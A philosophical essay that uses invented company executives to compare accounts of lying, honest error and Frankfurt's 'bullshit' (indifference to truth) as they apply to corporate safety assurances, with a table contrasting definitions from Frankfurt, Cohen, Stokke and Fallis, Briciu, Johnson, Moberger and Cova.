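# Indifference to Truth in Corporate Safety Assurances: How It Differs from Lying and Honest Error

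## What does it mean to speak without caring whether it is true?

Indifferent assertion means presenting a statement as information without caring whether it is true. The best-known analysis of the practice, which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023) called bullshit, is his *On Bullshit* (2005), a short book that began as a 1986 essay in the journal Raritan. It has sold more than a million copies, according to Prusak (2025) in *The Ethics of Deception*. Frankfurt distinguished this kind of speech from both lying and honest mistakes. He took his examples from conversation, oratory and advertising, but the category matters wherever people have to rely on a statement they cannot check, such as a company leader's assurance that a product is safe.

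### Four executives

Suppose the heads of four companies are each launching a new system. A journalist asks them about the risks, and each answers, "Our system is safe."

Ana spent weeks checking whether her system was safe before the launch. She read the test reports, pressed her engineers on the weak points and paid an outside team to look for faults. She believes that her system is safe, and she is right. Ben did the same checks and came to the same belief, but his system is unsafe because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Carla saw failed tests that convinced her that her system is dangerous, but she says it is safe anyway. Dev never asked whether his system is safe. He says it is because the launch script needed a line about safety and he liked the sound of this one, and he would have said it whatever the tests had shown. He doesn't know whether the system is safe,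 though his engineers may, and we aren't told whether it is.

All four executives make an assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. An engineer who says "if our system is safe, we can ship in May" utters the words "our system is safe" without claiming that it is. Philosophers often add that a speaker who asserts something presents it as true, but a person who guesses aloud also does this in a weaker way. None of the four executives gives the journalist any hint of guessing.

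The four executives' statements are also safety assurances, which speakers make to lead others to rely on a product, system or company being safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the philosopher Charles Fried's explanation of why people would rely on such statements. In Fried's view, a person who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, and invites the hearer to believe it more because of that promise than because of the evidence. Most people who hear the executives will never see a test report, so they have little besides the promise to rely on.

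Carla lies. On the traditional definition, a person lies by telling someone else something she believes to be false, intending them to believe it. The audience can be a crowd or the readers of an advertisement. The statement does not have to be false. The encyclopedia's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck the comrade is there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Likewise, Carla lies even if her tests were faulty and her system is sound. Philosophers dispute whether a liar must intend to deceive, because a frightened witness may give false testimony that he expects nobody to believe. A simpler definition avoids this dispute by defining a lie as an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false.

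Ben's statement is false, but he believed it, so he did not lie. He made an honest error, which is a false statement by someone who believed it and took reasonable care to get it right. If he had formed his view after only a glance at one slide, his statement would have been a careless assertion rather than an honest error, even though he believed it.

That leaves Dev, who is the speaker Frankfurt wanted to describe. Kotzee observes in a paper on bullshit and assertion that a person may assert something false for two main reasons. He may be mistaken, or he may deliberately say what he knows to be false. Dev, whose statement may not even be false, fits neither description. He has formed no view of the tests that could be mistaken, and he knows of nothing that contradicts him. Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson and Seana Shiffrin, define lying broadly enough to include him.

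### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt builds his account on an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein, who spent much of his philosophical energy fighting what he regarded as nonsense. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. When he called, she croaked that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt is not sure that it happened exactly this way, and he allows that Wittgenstein may have been making a joke that misfired, but he takes the report at face value to ask what Wittgenstein could have been objecting to.

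Pascal felt bad, but she claimed to feel the particular way a run-over dog feels, which she had no real idea of and had made no effort to learn. She was not lying, as she would have been if she had felt quite well. Nor had she made a careless slip while trying to describe something exactly. In Frankfurt's words, "she is not even trying" to get things right. Her statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor, as a lie must, on a belief that it is false. Frankfurt regards this "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit.

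He also thinks that Wittgenstein's reaction, if Pascal reported it correctly, was absurdly intolerant. The anecdote is useful partly because a figure of speech from a sickbed does no harm, so it shows the attitude with nothing at stake. Dev spoke about his company's tests in roughly the way Pascal spoke about injured dogs, but people will act on what Dev says.

A speaker who does not care whether a statement is true must care about something else, such as what listeners think of him. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about a great and blessed country whose founders had divine guidance. The orator would be lying if he wanted his listeners to believe things about the founders that he thought false, but he does not much mind what they believe about the founders. He wants them to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country's history and a proper humility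 before God. Dev may be doing much the same if he wants to come across as a leader who takes safety seriously.

Frankfurt uses the orator to illustrate a definition by the philosopher Max Black, who described humbug as a misrepresentation of one's own thoughts or feelings that stops short of lying, often through pretentious talk. Frankfurt thought this was close but not quite right, partly because pretentiousness is a common but not necessary motive. Another speaker might be indifferent to the truth because he wants to sell something or end an awkward interview.

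Frankfurt reaches his own view through the comparison with bluffing. Bluffing and lying both deceive, but he takes a lie to be a matter of falsity and a bluff to be a matter of fakery. A counterfeit can be an exact copy of the real thing, in which case the only thing wrong with it is how it was made. Similarly, someone who speaks without caring about the truth is faking, but may still get everything right. If Dev's system happens to be safe, his assurance is identical to Ana's and just as true, and the two differ only in how each speaker came to give them. A good safety record discovered afterwards would therefore not show that Dev had cared whether his assurance was true.

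Fakery also gives a speaker more freedom than lying does. In Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story*, a character recalls his father's advice: "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." As Frankfurt reads it, a liar has to insert one particular falsehood at one particular place among a person's other beliefs, so he must keep what he takes to be the truth in view. Carla therefore has to remember which tests failed, who else saw the results and what she should avoid mentioning. Dev is free, as Frankfurt puts it, "to fake the context as well". He can go on to say that safety is in the company's culture and that no competitor tests harder, as the occasion seems to require, because he knows of no fact that he has to avoid.

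### Unconcern, and hiding it

On Frankfurt's account, the speaker does not care whether what he says is true, and he hides this from his audience. Other philosophers have taken up this indifference under different names. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call it alethic indifference, from the Greek word for truth.

Frankfurt's discussion of the "bull session" shows why he needs the second part, which is easy to overlook. In a bull session, people talk loosely about religion, politics or sex, trying out opinions to hear how they sound and how others respond. Everyone understands that the speakers aren't committed to what they say. They are to some degree unconcerned with truth, but they don't pretend otherwise, so they deceive nobody. Dev would have done nothing wrong if he had suggested "our system is safe" as one of several lines at a meeting about slogans,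 but when he says it to a journalist at a launch, he is passing it off as a report.

Carla and Dev both pretend to be trying to tell the public how things are. Carla hides that she wants the public to believe something she thinks is false, while Dev hides that he doesn't care whether his statement is true. Frankfurt says of a speaker like Dev that "his intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it."

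The two audiences are deceived about different things. Frankfurt points out that a man who lies about how much money is in his pocket deceives his victim about both the money and his own mind. Carla's listeners are likewise wrong about both her system and what she believes. Dev's listeners may well be right about his system, but if his performance succeeds, they misunderstand what he was doing. They assume that someone in his position would have looked into the matter before speaking, and that his answer reflects what he found.

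Frankfurt also describes the difference in terms of reasons. Most people treat a statement's falsity as a reason not to make it, even if the reason is weak and they easily override it. Saint Augustine imagined a pure liar who lies for the joy of lying and so treats falsity as a reason to make a statement. The indifferent speaker doesn't treat falsity as a reason either way. Carla presumably feels the ordinary reason not to say something false and overrides it, but Dev doesn't feel that reason.

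Readers still disagree about how Frankfurt defined bullshit. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, finds two of Frankfurt's remarks inconsistent. The first is that nobody can lie without thinking he knows the truth, whereas bullshit "requires no such conviction", which suggests that a bullshitter may or may not have a view on the matter. The second is that indifference to truth is the essence of bullshit. Reitsma prefers to set the second aside, which leaves bullshit as deception by insinuation rather than by outright statement.

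The inconsistency looks smaller than that, because a speaker can have a belief about a statement without letting it affect whether she makes the statement. In Reitsma's own example, the Fourth of July orator might idly believe that God had a hand in founding the country, and still bring it up only because it makes her look profound. On this reading, Dev could suppose, if anyone made him think about it, that his system was probably fine, and his assurance would still be indifferent to truth as long as that supposition played no part in his giving it.

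### Advertising and public relations

Frankfurt wrote that advertising, public relations and politics are full of instances of bullshit so unmitigated that they can serve as "classic paradigms of the concept". He saw a difficulty here, because people associate bullshit with careless work, while these fields employ skilled specialists who use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word and image right. He answers that such specialists can attend closely to detail and still be lax, because they take great pains over the effect of their words without caring whether the words are true. Similarly, a company's staff and lawyers can revise a safety statement many times without anyone opening the test report.

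Reitsma uses an invented advertising team to show how much this depends on who is doing the work. Ed, Winnie and Edwina are making a commercial that hints that a weight-loss pill is safe and effective, though nobody has proved that it is either. Ed and Winnie know that the hint is dishonest. When somebody asks Ed directly, he lies and says that the pill has met the most rigorous scientific standards. Edwina has worked hard on what will sell the pill and has never thought about whether it is safe. She is in the same position as Dev, and Ed is in Carla's position once he answers.

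In *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), a review of the anniversary edition of Frankfurt's book, the philosopher Quassim Cassam objects to Frankfurt's use of advertising as an example. He argues that an advertiser who leaves out a product's poor safety record is far from indifferent to the facts, since he cares about them enough to hide them. That seems right about the advertiser Cassam describes, who is a Winnie, but it does not apply to Edwina. His objection does mean that advertising as a trade is a less clear example of indifference to truth than Frankfurt supposed, because either of them could produce the same polished statement about safety.

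Edwina's indifference is also local, in Reitsma's term. She may care a good deal about baseball trivia or German Romantic poetry, and she has to care about what her audience will find plausible, or the commercial will fail. Similarly, Dev may be scrupulous about his revenue figures. Calling his assurance indifferent describes one statement on one subject, not his general character. The indifference may not last long, either. If someone asks Edwina whether she has really made sure that the pill is safe, Reitsma thinks she will probably notice that she has read no medical studies, and if she then says anything misleading, she does so knowingly.

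The category therefore depends on the speaker's state of mind, as lying does. The four executives use identical words, so we can't classify them by their words alone. In *Donald Trump Is BS, Says Expert in BS*, a column he wrote for TIME during the 2016 presidential campaign, Frankfurt called the distinction between lying and bullshitting "fairly clear" but conceded that it was often uncertain whether Trump cared about the truth of what he said, and therefore which of the two he was doing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had proposed another kind of bullshit, prose so unclear that nobody could make it clear, which avoids this problem because it depends on the text itself. Frankfurt agreed that such prose exists but thought it much less important. Cohen's definition wouldn't help classify the executives, since "our system is safe" makes sense no matter who says it.

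The essay's most famous claim is that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because the indifferent speaker "pays no attention to it at all". The honest speaker and the liar, Frankfurt writes, are on opposite sides of the same game, since each responds to the facts as he understands them, even though the liar defies the authority of the truth. Frankfurt worried chiefly that the habit of bullshitting wears away a person's capacity to attend to the facts, and he thought it was common because people so often have to talk about things they know little about. Applied to the four executives, the claim makes Dev a greater enemy of the truth than Carla, who saw the failed tests and hid them, even if Dev's system is perfectly safe.

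## Is the speaker careless about the truth, the evidence or the question asked?

Dev is an easy case for Frankfurt's account because he doesn't care at all whether what he says is true. Other speakers care about the truth up to a point, yet many philosophers think they are bullshitting too. Philosophers have proposed several definitions to cover these speakers but have yet to agree on one, as Zubia Landa (2025) notes in *On bullshit and lies*. Some definitions replace indifference to truth with carelessness about the evidence or indifference to the question asked. Others are based only on the words, not the speaker's state of mind.

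Three more executives help show how the definitions differ. Farah sincerely believes, on instinct, that her system is safe. She hasn't read the test reports, and when an engineer raised a doubt, she told him that her instincts had never let her down. Greg read a briefing in which a colleague reported that the system had passed its tests. He believed it because earlier briefings had been reliable, and he doesn't know that the colleague never opened the test reports. Like Dev, Farah and Greg both tell the journalist, "Our system is safe."

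Hana knows that her test results are mixed and would rather not discuss them. When the journalist asks whether her system is safe, she replies that safety was one of the company's founding values, that two hundred people work on it, and that it comes up at every board meeting. She had her staff check these remarks, and all of them are true.

Frankfurt's definition covers only Dev. Farah and Greg say what they believe, and Hana took trouble to get her facts right.

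### The honest person who repeats nonsense

G. A. Cohen disagrees with Frankfurt about people like Greg. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen wanted to analyse the product of the activity that Frankfurt had analysed. He imagines an honest person who reads some bullshit, believes it and repeats it. She shows no disregard for the truth, but Cohen thinks that what she says is still bullshit. He also imagines someone who doesn't care about the truth and happens to say something true, which in Cohen's sense is not bullshit. He concludes that the speaker's indifference is neither necessary nor sufficient for one kind of bullshit.

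Cohen had in mind academic prose, especially the work of the French Marxists around Louis Althusser. He called a text bullshit if nobody could clarify it without producing something no longer recognisable as what the author wrote. He suggested testing for this kind of unclarity by adding or removing a "not". If the statement is just as plausible afterwards, nobody has grasped what it claims.

Hana's remarks are as clear as "our system is safe", since adding a "not" would make them sound very different. Cohen allowed that other defects can also make a text bullshit, such as arguments that are grossly insensitive to the evidence, but "our system is safe" contains no argument.

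Cohen's definition has problems even in academic life. According to Prospect, Frankfurt complained that Cohen refused to define "clear", on which everything else depends. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, points out that only outright nonsense is equally plausible with and without a "not", so Cohen's category covers only nonsense. Johnson (2010), in *Bullshit Advertising*, argues that the speaker's attitude must matter, because it would be odd to say that a delusional man was talking bullshit, even if his words were impossible to clarify.

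The honest repeater remains a good example even if Cohen's definition fails. In Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* (2018), the philosopher Jonathan Webber argues that to bullshit is to produce bullshit, and that someone who sincerely repeats it is only speaking bullshit that somebody else produced. Greg's colleague was therefore bullshitting when he wrote the briefing, but Greg was not when he repeated it. This matters in a company because the person who gives an assurance often did not write it, so the person who was indifferent to the truth may be someone the public never hears from.

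### The politician who says nothing false

Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, describes Thomas Carson's best-known counterexample to Frankfurt, a politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support a right to it. An interviewer asks her whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that then protected abortion rights. She answers that many factors matter, that the Court is a pillar of democracy, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind who follows the Constitution as written. She is careful about the truth because she doesn't want to be caught saying something false on television. Carson thinks she is still bullshitting.

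Hana does what the politician does. The linguist Jörg Meibauer disagrees with Carson about such speakers. He holds that they are merely evasive, because they are not indifferent to the truth.

Stokke and Fallis built their 2017 definition partly to cover Carson's politician. They treat conversation as a shared inquiry in which people pool true information to find out how things are. At any point the inquiry has a local aim, which is to answer a question that the speakers have openly or tacitly taken up, such as when the bus leaves or whether a product is safe. This is the question under discussion. On their definition, a speaker is bullshitting relative to such a question if and only if she meets two conditions:

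- She offers a statement as an answer to the question.
- She is not concerned that it be an answer that her evidence suggests is true, and she is not concerned that it be an answer that her evidence suggests is false either.

Ana meets only the first condition, since she wants to give the answer that her evidence supports. Carla also meets only the first, since she wants the journalist to accept one particular answer that she believes is false. Dev meets both, because he offers an answer and doesn't care which answer the evidence supports. Hana cares whether her remarks are true, but not whether they give a true answer to the journalist's question. The journalist learns nothing about the system's safety from hearing about the board meetings.

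How we should judge Hana depends on the question she was answering. If the journalist had asked how her company organises its safety work, the same remarks would have been a direct and honest reply.

The definition also leaves out Farah. She wants to give a true answer and takes her feeling to be good evidence for one, so she is not indifferent in the way the definition requires. Briciu regards this as the definition's main shortcoming, since it excludes sincere believers in conspiracy theories and people who rely on gut feeling. Stokke and Fallis accepted that it would not cover every honest speaker of nonsense. They have since explored another test, based on whether a speaker's reasons for making a statement would change with her belief about its truth.

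Cova thinks the definition also covers too many people. He describes a philosophy student who hears that other scholars reject his teacher's reading of a great philosopher. The student doesn't care who is right, gives the teacher's reading in the exam, and passes. Cova also describes Bob, who has an illness with very good and very bad days. Bob is tired of people asking about it and now says "fine" without thinking about how he is. Both seem to meet the definition, but calling either a bullshitter sounds strange. Stokke and Fallis could reply that an exam answer is not a contribution to an inquiry, but Cova notes that their definition would then no longer cover another of Carson's examples, which also involves a student.

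### Carelessness about the evidence

Briciu starts from people like Farah. His real-life example is Donald Trump, who told the Washington Post in 2018 that his gut sometimes tells him more than other people's brains do. Briciu isn't sure Trump meant it, but he is sure some people think this way. Such a person cares about being right but ignores the evidence. Briciu also borrows Stokke's character Lisa, who is excited about a fishing trip and announces that the fishing at the lake is outstanding. She hopes this is true but has no idea whether it is.

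Briciu thinks even the definition these cases suggest, that bullshit is indifference to evidence, is too narrow. He cites the philosopher Michael Wreen's example of a man who spends years devising a system for beating casinos, then lectures about it across the United States. The man isn't indifferent to the evidence, but he has handled it very badly, and his system is full of silly errors. Briciu draws on the philosopher Alan White's distinction between indifference, which is an attitude, and carelessness, which is a failure to take care. Someone may care a great deal about not passing on a virus and still forget to take precautions. Briciu's final definition is that a speaker bullshits if and only if she is careless about the evidence for what she states or implies.

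He explains the fault using the work of the British philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity with its own norms, which he called maxims. Grice asked speakers, under the heading of Quality, to try to make their contributions true. He added two more specific maxims: do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say anything for which you lack adequate evidence. Carla breaks the maxim about belief, while Farah breaks only the one about evidence.

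Listeners normally assume that a speaker is following both maxims. Briciu compares this to a plain gold ring on the third finger of the left hand, which gives onlookers reason to think the wearer is married. Speakers whose evidence is weak can warn listeners with a word such as "apparently" or "reportedly". Farah gives no such warning, so the journalist can fairly assume that her claim rests on something better than a feeling.

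Much then depends on what counts as adequate evidence. The linguist Marta Dynel leaves this to the speaker, in which case Farah has done nothing wrong, because she considers her gut feeling adequate. Briciu argues that the standard has to come from the subject and the setting. Someone who has read about a quarrel in a reliable newspaper knows enough to repeat the story, but a claim about a scientific hypothesis has to meet the standards of that science. Greg's case depends on where a safety assurance falls between these two cases. A briefing from a trusted colleague might be enough for a remark to a friend but not for a statement to the public about a product that could hurt people.

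The setting can also affect whether a statement needs evidence at all. Stokke raised an objection using the example of Stella, a devout teacher who says in private that God created the species, while admitting that the scientific evidence is against her. He thinks she is surely not bullshitting. Briciu replies that Stella is professing her faith in private, but would be claiming knowledge, and would need evidence, if she said the same thing at a biology seminar. By the same reasoning, an executive who tells her team at the launch party that she believes in the product isn't giving a safety assurance.

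Briciu regards evasion as a way of misleading people that is distinct from bullshit and relies on their expectation that a reply will be relevant. His definition of bullshit therefore covers Farah and excludes Hana, the reverse of Stokke and Fallis's result.

### Competing interests and lack of care

Johnson looks at what pushes the truth aside. His motivating example is a student whose essay is badly confused because she didn't work hard enough. She wants a good grade and knows that she needs true answers to get one, so she isn't indifferent to the truth, but teachers readily call such essays bullshit. On his definition, a person bullshits when, and only when:

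- she asserts something, openly or by implication;
- a competing interest outweighs or replaces her impartial interest in the truth, either when she makes the assertion or earlier, when she comes to believe it;
- nothing excuses this; and
- if she makes the assertion openly, she does not believe it to be false, since that would be a lie.

The interest has to compete with the truth, so a scientist who wants only fame isn't bullshitting if she pursues it through rigorous research. The student's competing interest is presumably saving effort. To illustrate an excuse, Johnson imagines kidnappers forcing two journalists at gunpoint to declare that a verse of the Koran is true, when neither knows what it says.

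Dev meets all four conditions, since he cared more about whether his line sounded good than whether it was true, and he had no excuse. Farah meets them if she trusts her gut because she badly wants to launch on time, since a competing interest has then shaped her belief that the system is safe. If she is simply overconfident, she doesn't meet them. Hana meets the conditions if her remarks imply that the system is safe, because Johnson includes implied assertions and excludes only open lies.

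The definition suits business well because an interest in sales is always present there, but that also makes the definition hard to apply. Every executive in these examples wants the launch to succeed, including Ana, and it is difficult to tell from outside whether that wish outweighed her interest in the truth. Johnson argues that advertisers who rely on obvious fallacies must be putting sales first, because they can't be too ignorant to notice the fallacies. A plain statement that a system is safe contains no obvious fallacy from which to draw that conclusion.

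Moberger (2020), in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, does not require a competing interest. He defines bullshit as the product of a culpable lack of conscientiousness about the truth. Some astrologers, for example, are frauds who don't care whether their claims are true, but many are sincere, and he considers astrology bullshit in both cases. He argues that a person can want her claims to be true and still take too little care to get them right, which describes Farah well. The lack of care has to be the speaker's fault, so an actor reciting lines and a person in acute psychosis are not bullshitting.

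Moberger admits that most people are sometimes less than fully conscientious, so a statement counts as bullshit only if it falls below some minimum. He doesn't think anyone can say precisely where the minimum lies, and suggests looking for systematic fallacies, such as cherry-picking. This may work for a book on astrology, but it helps little with a single sentence at a product launch. He also suggests in a note that the verb "bullshit" may be narrower than the noun, so that a sincere astrologer produces bullshit without, in the ordinary sense, bullshitting.

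Definitions based on care can cover too much. In another of Cova's examples, John generally trusts documentaries and repeats a claim he heard in one. In one version the claim is that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in the other it is that homeopathy doesn't work. He is equally careful in both, but only the cancer claim seems to be bullshit. Most people pass on most of what they know in much the same way, so a strict standard of care would make most conversation bullshit. Webber's distinction weakens this objection, because John can repeat other people's bullshit in the cancer version without being a bullshitter in either. But it doesn't help with people who form their own views casually, as nearly everybody sometimes does.

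### Polished truths

Cova also thinks all definitions based on the speaker's attitude miss some obvious cases. A French restaurant lists fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". A student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet writes on his CV that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory. Both writers took care to be accurate, and both answered their readers' question. A company could do the same by describing two engineers with a checklist as a multi-layered assurance framework.

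Cova argues that the menu writer still cares about the truth, even if only because angry diners would complain. A scientist may check her results carefully only because she wants a Nobel Prize, and nobody would call her findings bullshit. Most liars don't care about truth for its own sake either, so if that were enough for bullshit, most lies would be bullshit too.

His own definition concerns the claim, not the person who makes it. A claim is bullshit if it appears to be, or is presented as, an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find it much less interesting. Such a person understands the terms, can spot bad reasoning and knows what most people around her know. She asks what the claim means and looks up whatever is easy to find. She may discover that it is meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with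 evidence, or irrelevant to the discussion. The definition explains why people call the output of random phrase generators bullshit, even though a generator has no attitude to the truth.

Hana's remarks are bullshit by this standard, since a moment's thought shows that they don't bear on whether the system works safely. The other executives' statements are harder to judge. Ana and Dev say the same thing, so if their systems are equally well documented, both must get the same verdict. If the test reports are kept in a company's private files, a quick check may not expose even Carla's lie.

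Cova defines bullshitting separately, and this definition does concern the speaker. A bullshitter cares more about the general impression she makes than about the particular things she gets people to believe, and she knows she has no good reason to think that what she says or hints at supports that impression. This fits Hana, who wants to sound reassuring and knows that the tests are mixed. It fits Dev only if he realises that he has nothing to back up his answer. If that has never occurred to him, the definition doesn't count him as a bullshitter, which seems wrong, because his fault is that he never thought about it.

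### Which definition fits safety assurances

The table shows who counts as bullshitting under each definition, except in the rows for Cohen and for Cova's definition of a claim, which are about the words themselves. Carson has no row because he contributed a counterexample rather than a definition.

| Definition | Dev, who never asked | Farah, who trusts her gut | Greg, who repeats a briefing | Hana, who talks about values |
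|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: hidden indifference to truth | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohen: words that nobody could make clear | No | No | No | No |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2017: indifference to whether the question gets a true or a false answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Briciu: carelessness about evidence | Yes | Yes | Only if a public assurance needs more than a briefing | No |
| Johnson: a competing interest displaces the interest in truth | Yes | Only if a competing interest lies behind her confidence | No, unless he believed the briefing because it suited him | Yes, if she implies that the system is safe |
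| Moberger: culpable lack of conscientiousness | Yes | Yes | No, if his trust was reasonable | No |
| Cova, on the claim: less interesting than it looks | Depends on what a quick check would show | Depends on what a quick check would show | Depends on what a quick check would show | Yes |
| Cova, on the speaker: an impression she knows to be unsupported | Yes, if he realises he has no grounds | No | No | Yes |

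The 2017 definition by Stokke and Fallis seems to fit safety assurances best. People who ask whether a product is safe want a true answer, and neither Dev nor Hana is trying to give them one. Frankfurt's definition excludes Hana, although a careful communications team would produce a reply like hers. Cova's objections about the exam and about Bob matter less here. An examiner doesn't depend on a student to find out what a philosopher meant, and few people treat "fine" as a medical report. But a safety assurance is by definition something the speaker wants others to rely on.

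This definition slightly changes the meaning of indifferent assertion. A speaker can care whether her words are true and still count as indifferent, if she doesn't care whether they give a true answer to the question. People can also disagree about what the question was. Hana could claim afterwards that she thought the journalist was asking about the company's culture, and if the journalist's wording was loose, her claim might be reasonable. The definition also excludes the company with two engineers and a checklist, which gives a true answer to the question but makes it sound far grander than it is.

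The main drawback of the narrower definition is that it doesn't count Farah's assurance as indifferent. Her assurance is no more reliable than Dev's, so someone who cared only about reliability would have good reason to prefer Briciu's definition. But that definition puts Farah and Dev in the same category, although she believes what she says and he has no view. The narrower definition keeps this difference by classifying her assertion as careless and his as indifferent.

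## Is an unchecked assurance just a lie, or just a careless mistake?

A sceptic could accept everything Frankfurt says about Dev and still doubt that indifferent assertion needs its own name, because "lie" or "careless" may already fully describe what Dev did. Many people would say he lied, since he told the public something he didn't believe, and many would also call him careless, since he spoke without checking.

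### Saying what one doesn't believe

The traditional definition requires a liar to believe that her statement is false. Some philosophers require only that she not believe it is true. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* illustrates the appeal of this looser definition with George, a political leader who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain that Iraq has none, he is lying. But if he thinks only that it probably has none, he doesn't quite believe that his statement is false, and it is unclear whether he meets the traditional definition. He meets the looser one, because he doesn't believe that the statement is true either. So does Dev, who has no belief about his system at all.

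For this reason, Marsili thinks the looser definition is too broad. Jennifer Saul, Meibauer and Stokke also regard speech like Dev's as misleading rather than lying, though Carson and Gabriel Falkenberg are more willing to call it lying. Carson also considered a stricter condition, that a liar must think her statement is at least probably false. Marsili objects that "probably" is an arbitrary threshold. If a speaker who is 75% confident that her statement is false is lying, it is hard to see why one who is 60% confident isn't. He proposes instead that a liar must be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. This covers George when he has doubts, but not Dev, who leans neither way.

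The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "lie", and I doubt anyone's intuitions about Dev are firm enough to settle it.

Even if we adopt the looser definition, it doesn't pick out the people who don't care about the truth. An executive might agonise over her test results, fail to decide what they show, and blurt out "it's safe" when a journalist presses her. She lacks the belief that it's safe, so the looser definition makes her a liar, although she cares a great deal about the truth. Dev, on the other hand, would stop being a liar if he idly supposed that his system was probably fine, even if the thought had no influence on what he said.

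### Sounding more certain than one is

Ivan, another executive, has read his test reports carefully and thinks it 60% likely that his system is safe. He tells the journalist, "Our system is safe." He leans towards believing this, so he isn't lying by Marsili's standard, but he sounds much surer than he is. If overstating his confidence is a kind of lie, then perhaps Dev, who sounds sure but has no view, tells a worse one.

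Jung (2026) defends roughly this view in *Gradual Lies*, arguing that both belief and assertion come in degrees. "I think" weakens an assertion and "I swear" strengthens it, and the degree of lying is the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief. Ivan could therefore make his statement less of a lie by putting "I think" in front of it. Awkwardly, this view implies that nearly everybody lies a little, since Jung accepts that speakers are almost never completely certain. He could avoid this by saying that a flat assertion expresses less than certainty, but then he would need to say how much less.

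Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, makes a stronger case against speakers like Ivan by asking what makes liars blameworthy. People need accurate beliefs to get what they want, and a liar expects to make the beliefs of anyone who trusts her less accurate. Krauss calls this loss "expected epistemic damage", and argues that a speaker can expect to cause it without disbelieving what she says. Suppose she is 51% confident of a claim and her listener is 50% confident. She asserts it flatly, and his confidence rises to 80% because he assumes she is far surer than she is. By her own estimate, his old view was almost exactly right and she has made it worse.

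Krauss thinks this speaker is blameworthy in the same way as a liar, only less so. Excluding her from the definition of lying because she doesn't disbelieve her statement would be like defining theft as taking property worth at least $100. He therefore replaces the requirement of disbelief with a requirement that the speaker expect her statement to leave a trusting audience worse off.

He leaves open how to measure inaccuracy. One common method squares the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. The damage a speaker should expect is then the squared distance between her confidence and the listener's new confidence, minus the squared distance between hers and the listener's old one. Suppose the journalist moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on hearing that a system is safe:

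- Ivan, at 0.6, should expect damage of (0.9 − 0.6)² − (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.08.
- Carla, if she gives her system a 5% chance of being safe, should expect (0.9 − 0.05)² − (0.5 − 0.05)² = 0.52.

Both expect to leave the journalist worse informed, and Carla's figure is six and a half times Ivan's. But a wary journalist whose confidence rose only from 0.5 to 0.65 would end up closer to Ivan's view than she began. Ivan could then say the same words in the same state of mind without meeting Krauss's requirement.

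In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili rejects the requirement, arguing that a definition of lying must first match what people ordinarily call lies and that Krauss's doesn't. Suppose Carla assures an investor that her system is safe when he is already completely certain that it is. She can't make him any more wrong than he is, so she expects to do no damage, yet she is plainly lying. Marsili regards the speaker at 51% as a borderline case who probably isn't lying. He accepts, though, that expected damage helps to explain what is wrong with deception, which most lies involve.

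In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili discusses a case very close to Ivan's, in which George is 75% confident that Iraq has the weapons and says flatly that it does. Marsili thinks the statement is inaccurate and perhaps misleading, but not a lie. He also notes that more matters than the size of the gap between George's confidence and the confidence he expresses. If George said "certainly", he would overstate his confidence by 25 points, and if he said "perhaps", which Marsili places at 50%, he would understate it by the same amount. Most people would mind the overstatement more, because "certainly" commits him more strongly to the claim.

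All these arguments assume that a flat statement conveys considerable confidence. *Belief is weak* defends this assumption, arguing that a person can believe something with relatively little confidence but needs nearly complete confidence to assert it. If *Belief is weak* is right, Ivan may well believe that his system is safe without being entitled to say so. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, disagree. In their example, Liam is waiting for a friend to bring takeaway and thinks it 55% likely that the friend will choose Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When somebody asks what the friend will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian," and nobody would accuse him of overstating.

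Liam's example doesn't help Ivan much. Mandelkern and Dorst think the standard for assertion varies with the setting and is low where everyone knows that nobody can be certain, as with predictions about dinner. But people who hear an executive talk about safety assume that she has seen evidence they haven't. The example helps Dev even less, because Mandelkern and Dorst still expect speakers to say what they believe.

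Ivan's fault is different from Dev's. Ivan formed a view from the evidence but stated it too strongly, and he could have corrected this by adding "probably". Dev would have been just as indifferent to the truth if he had said "our system is probably safe".

### Claiming to have grounds

Dev might still be lying about himself. Benton's *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge* starts from a rule many philosophers accept, that one must assert only what one knows. Because speakers implicitly grasp this rule, anyone who asserts something represents herself as knowing it. Other philosophers prefer a weaker rule that requires only belief or adequate evidence, but Dev has neither. He has presented himself as having grounds for his answer when he has none. A similar argument appears in the law of fraud.

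On the usual view, however, a lie has to be something the speaker says, and Dev said nothing about his grounds. Marsili gives the example of a student who tells the dean that a professor was sober during yesterday's lecture, to suggest that he usually isn't. The professor was sober, so the student has misled the dean without lying. Dev likewise spoke only about his system, and left the journalist to infer that he had checked. If she had asked whether he had checked and he had said yes, knowing that he hadn't, he would have lied.

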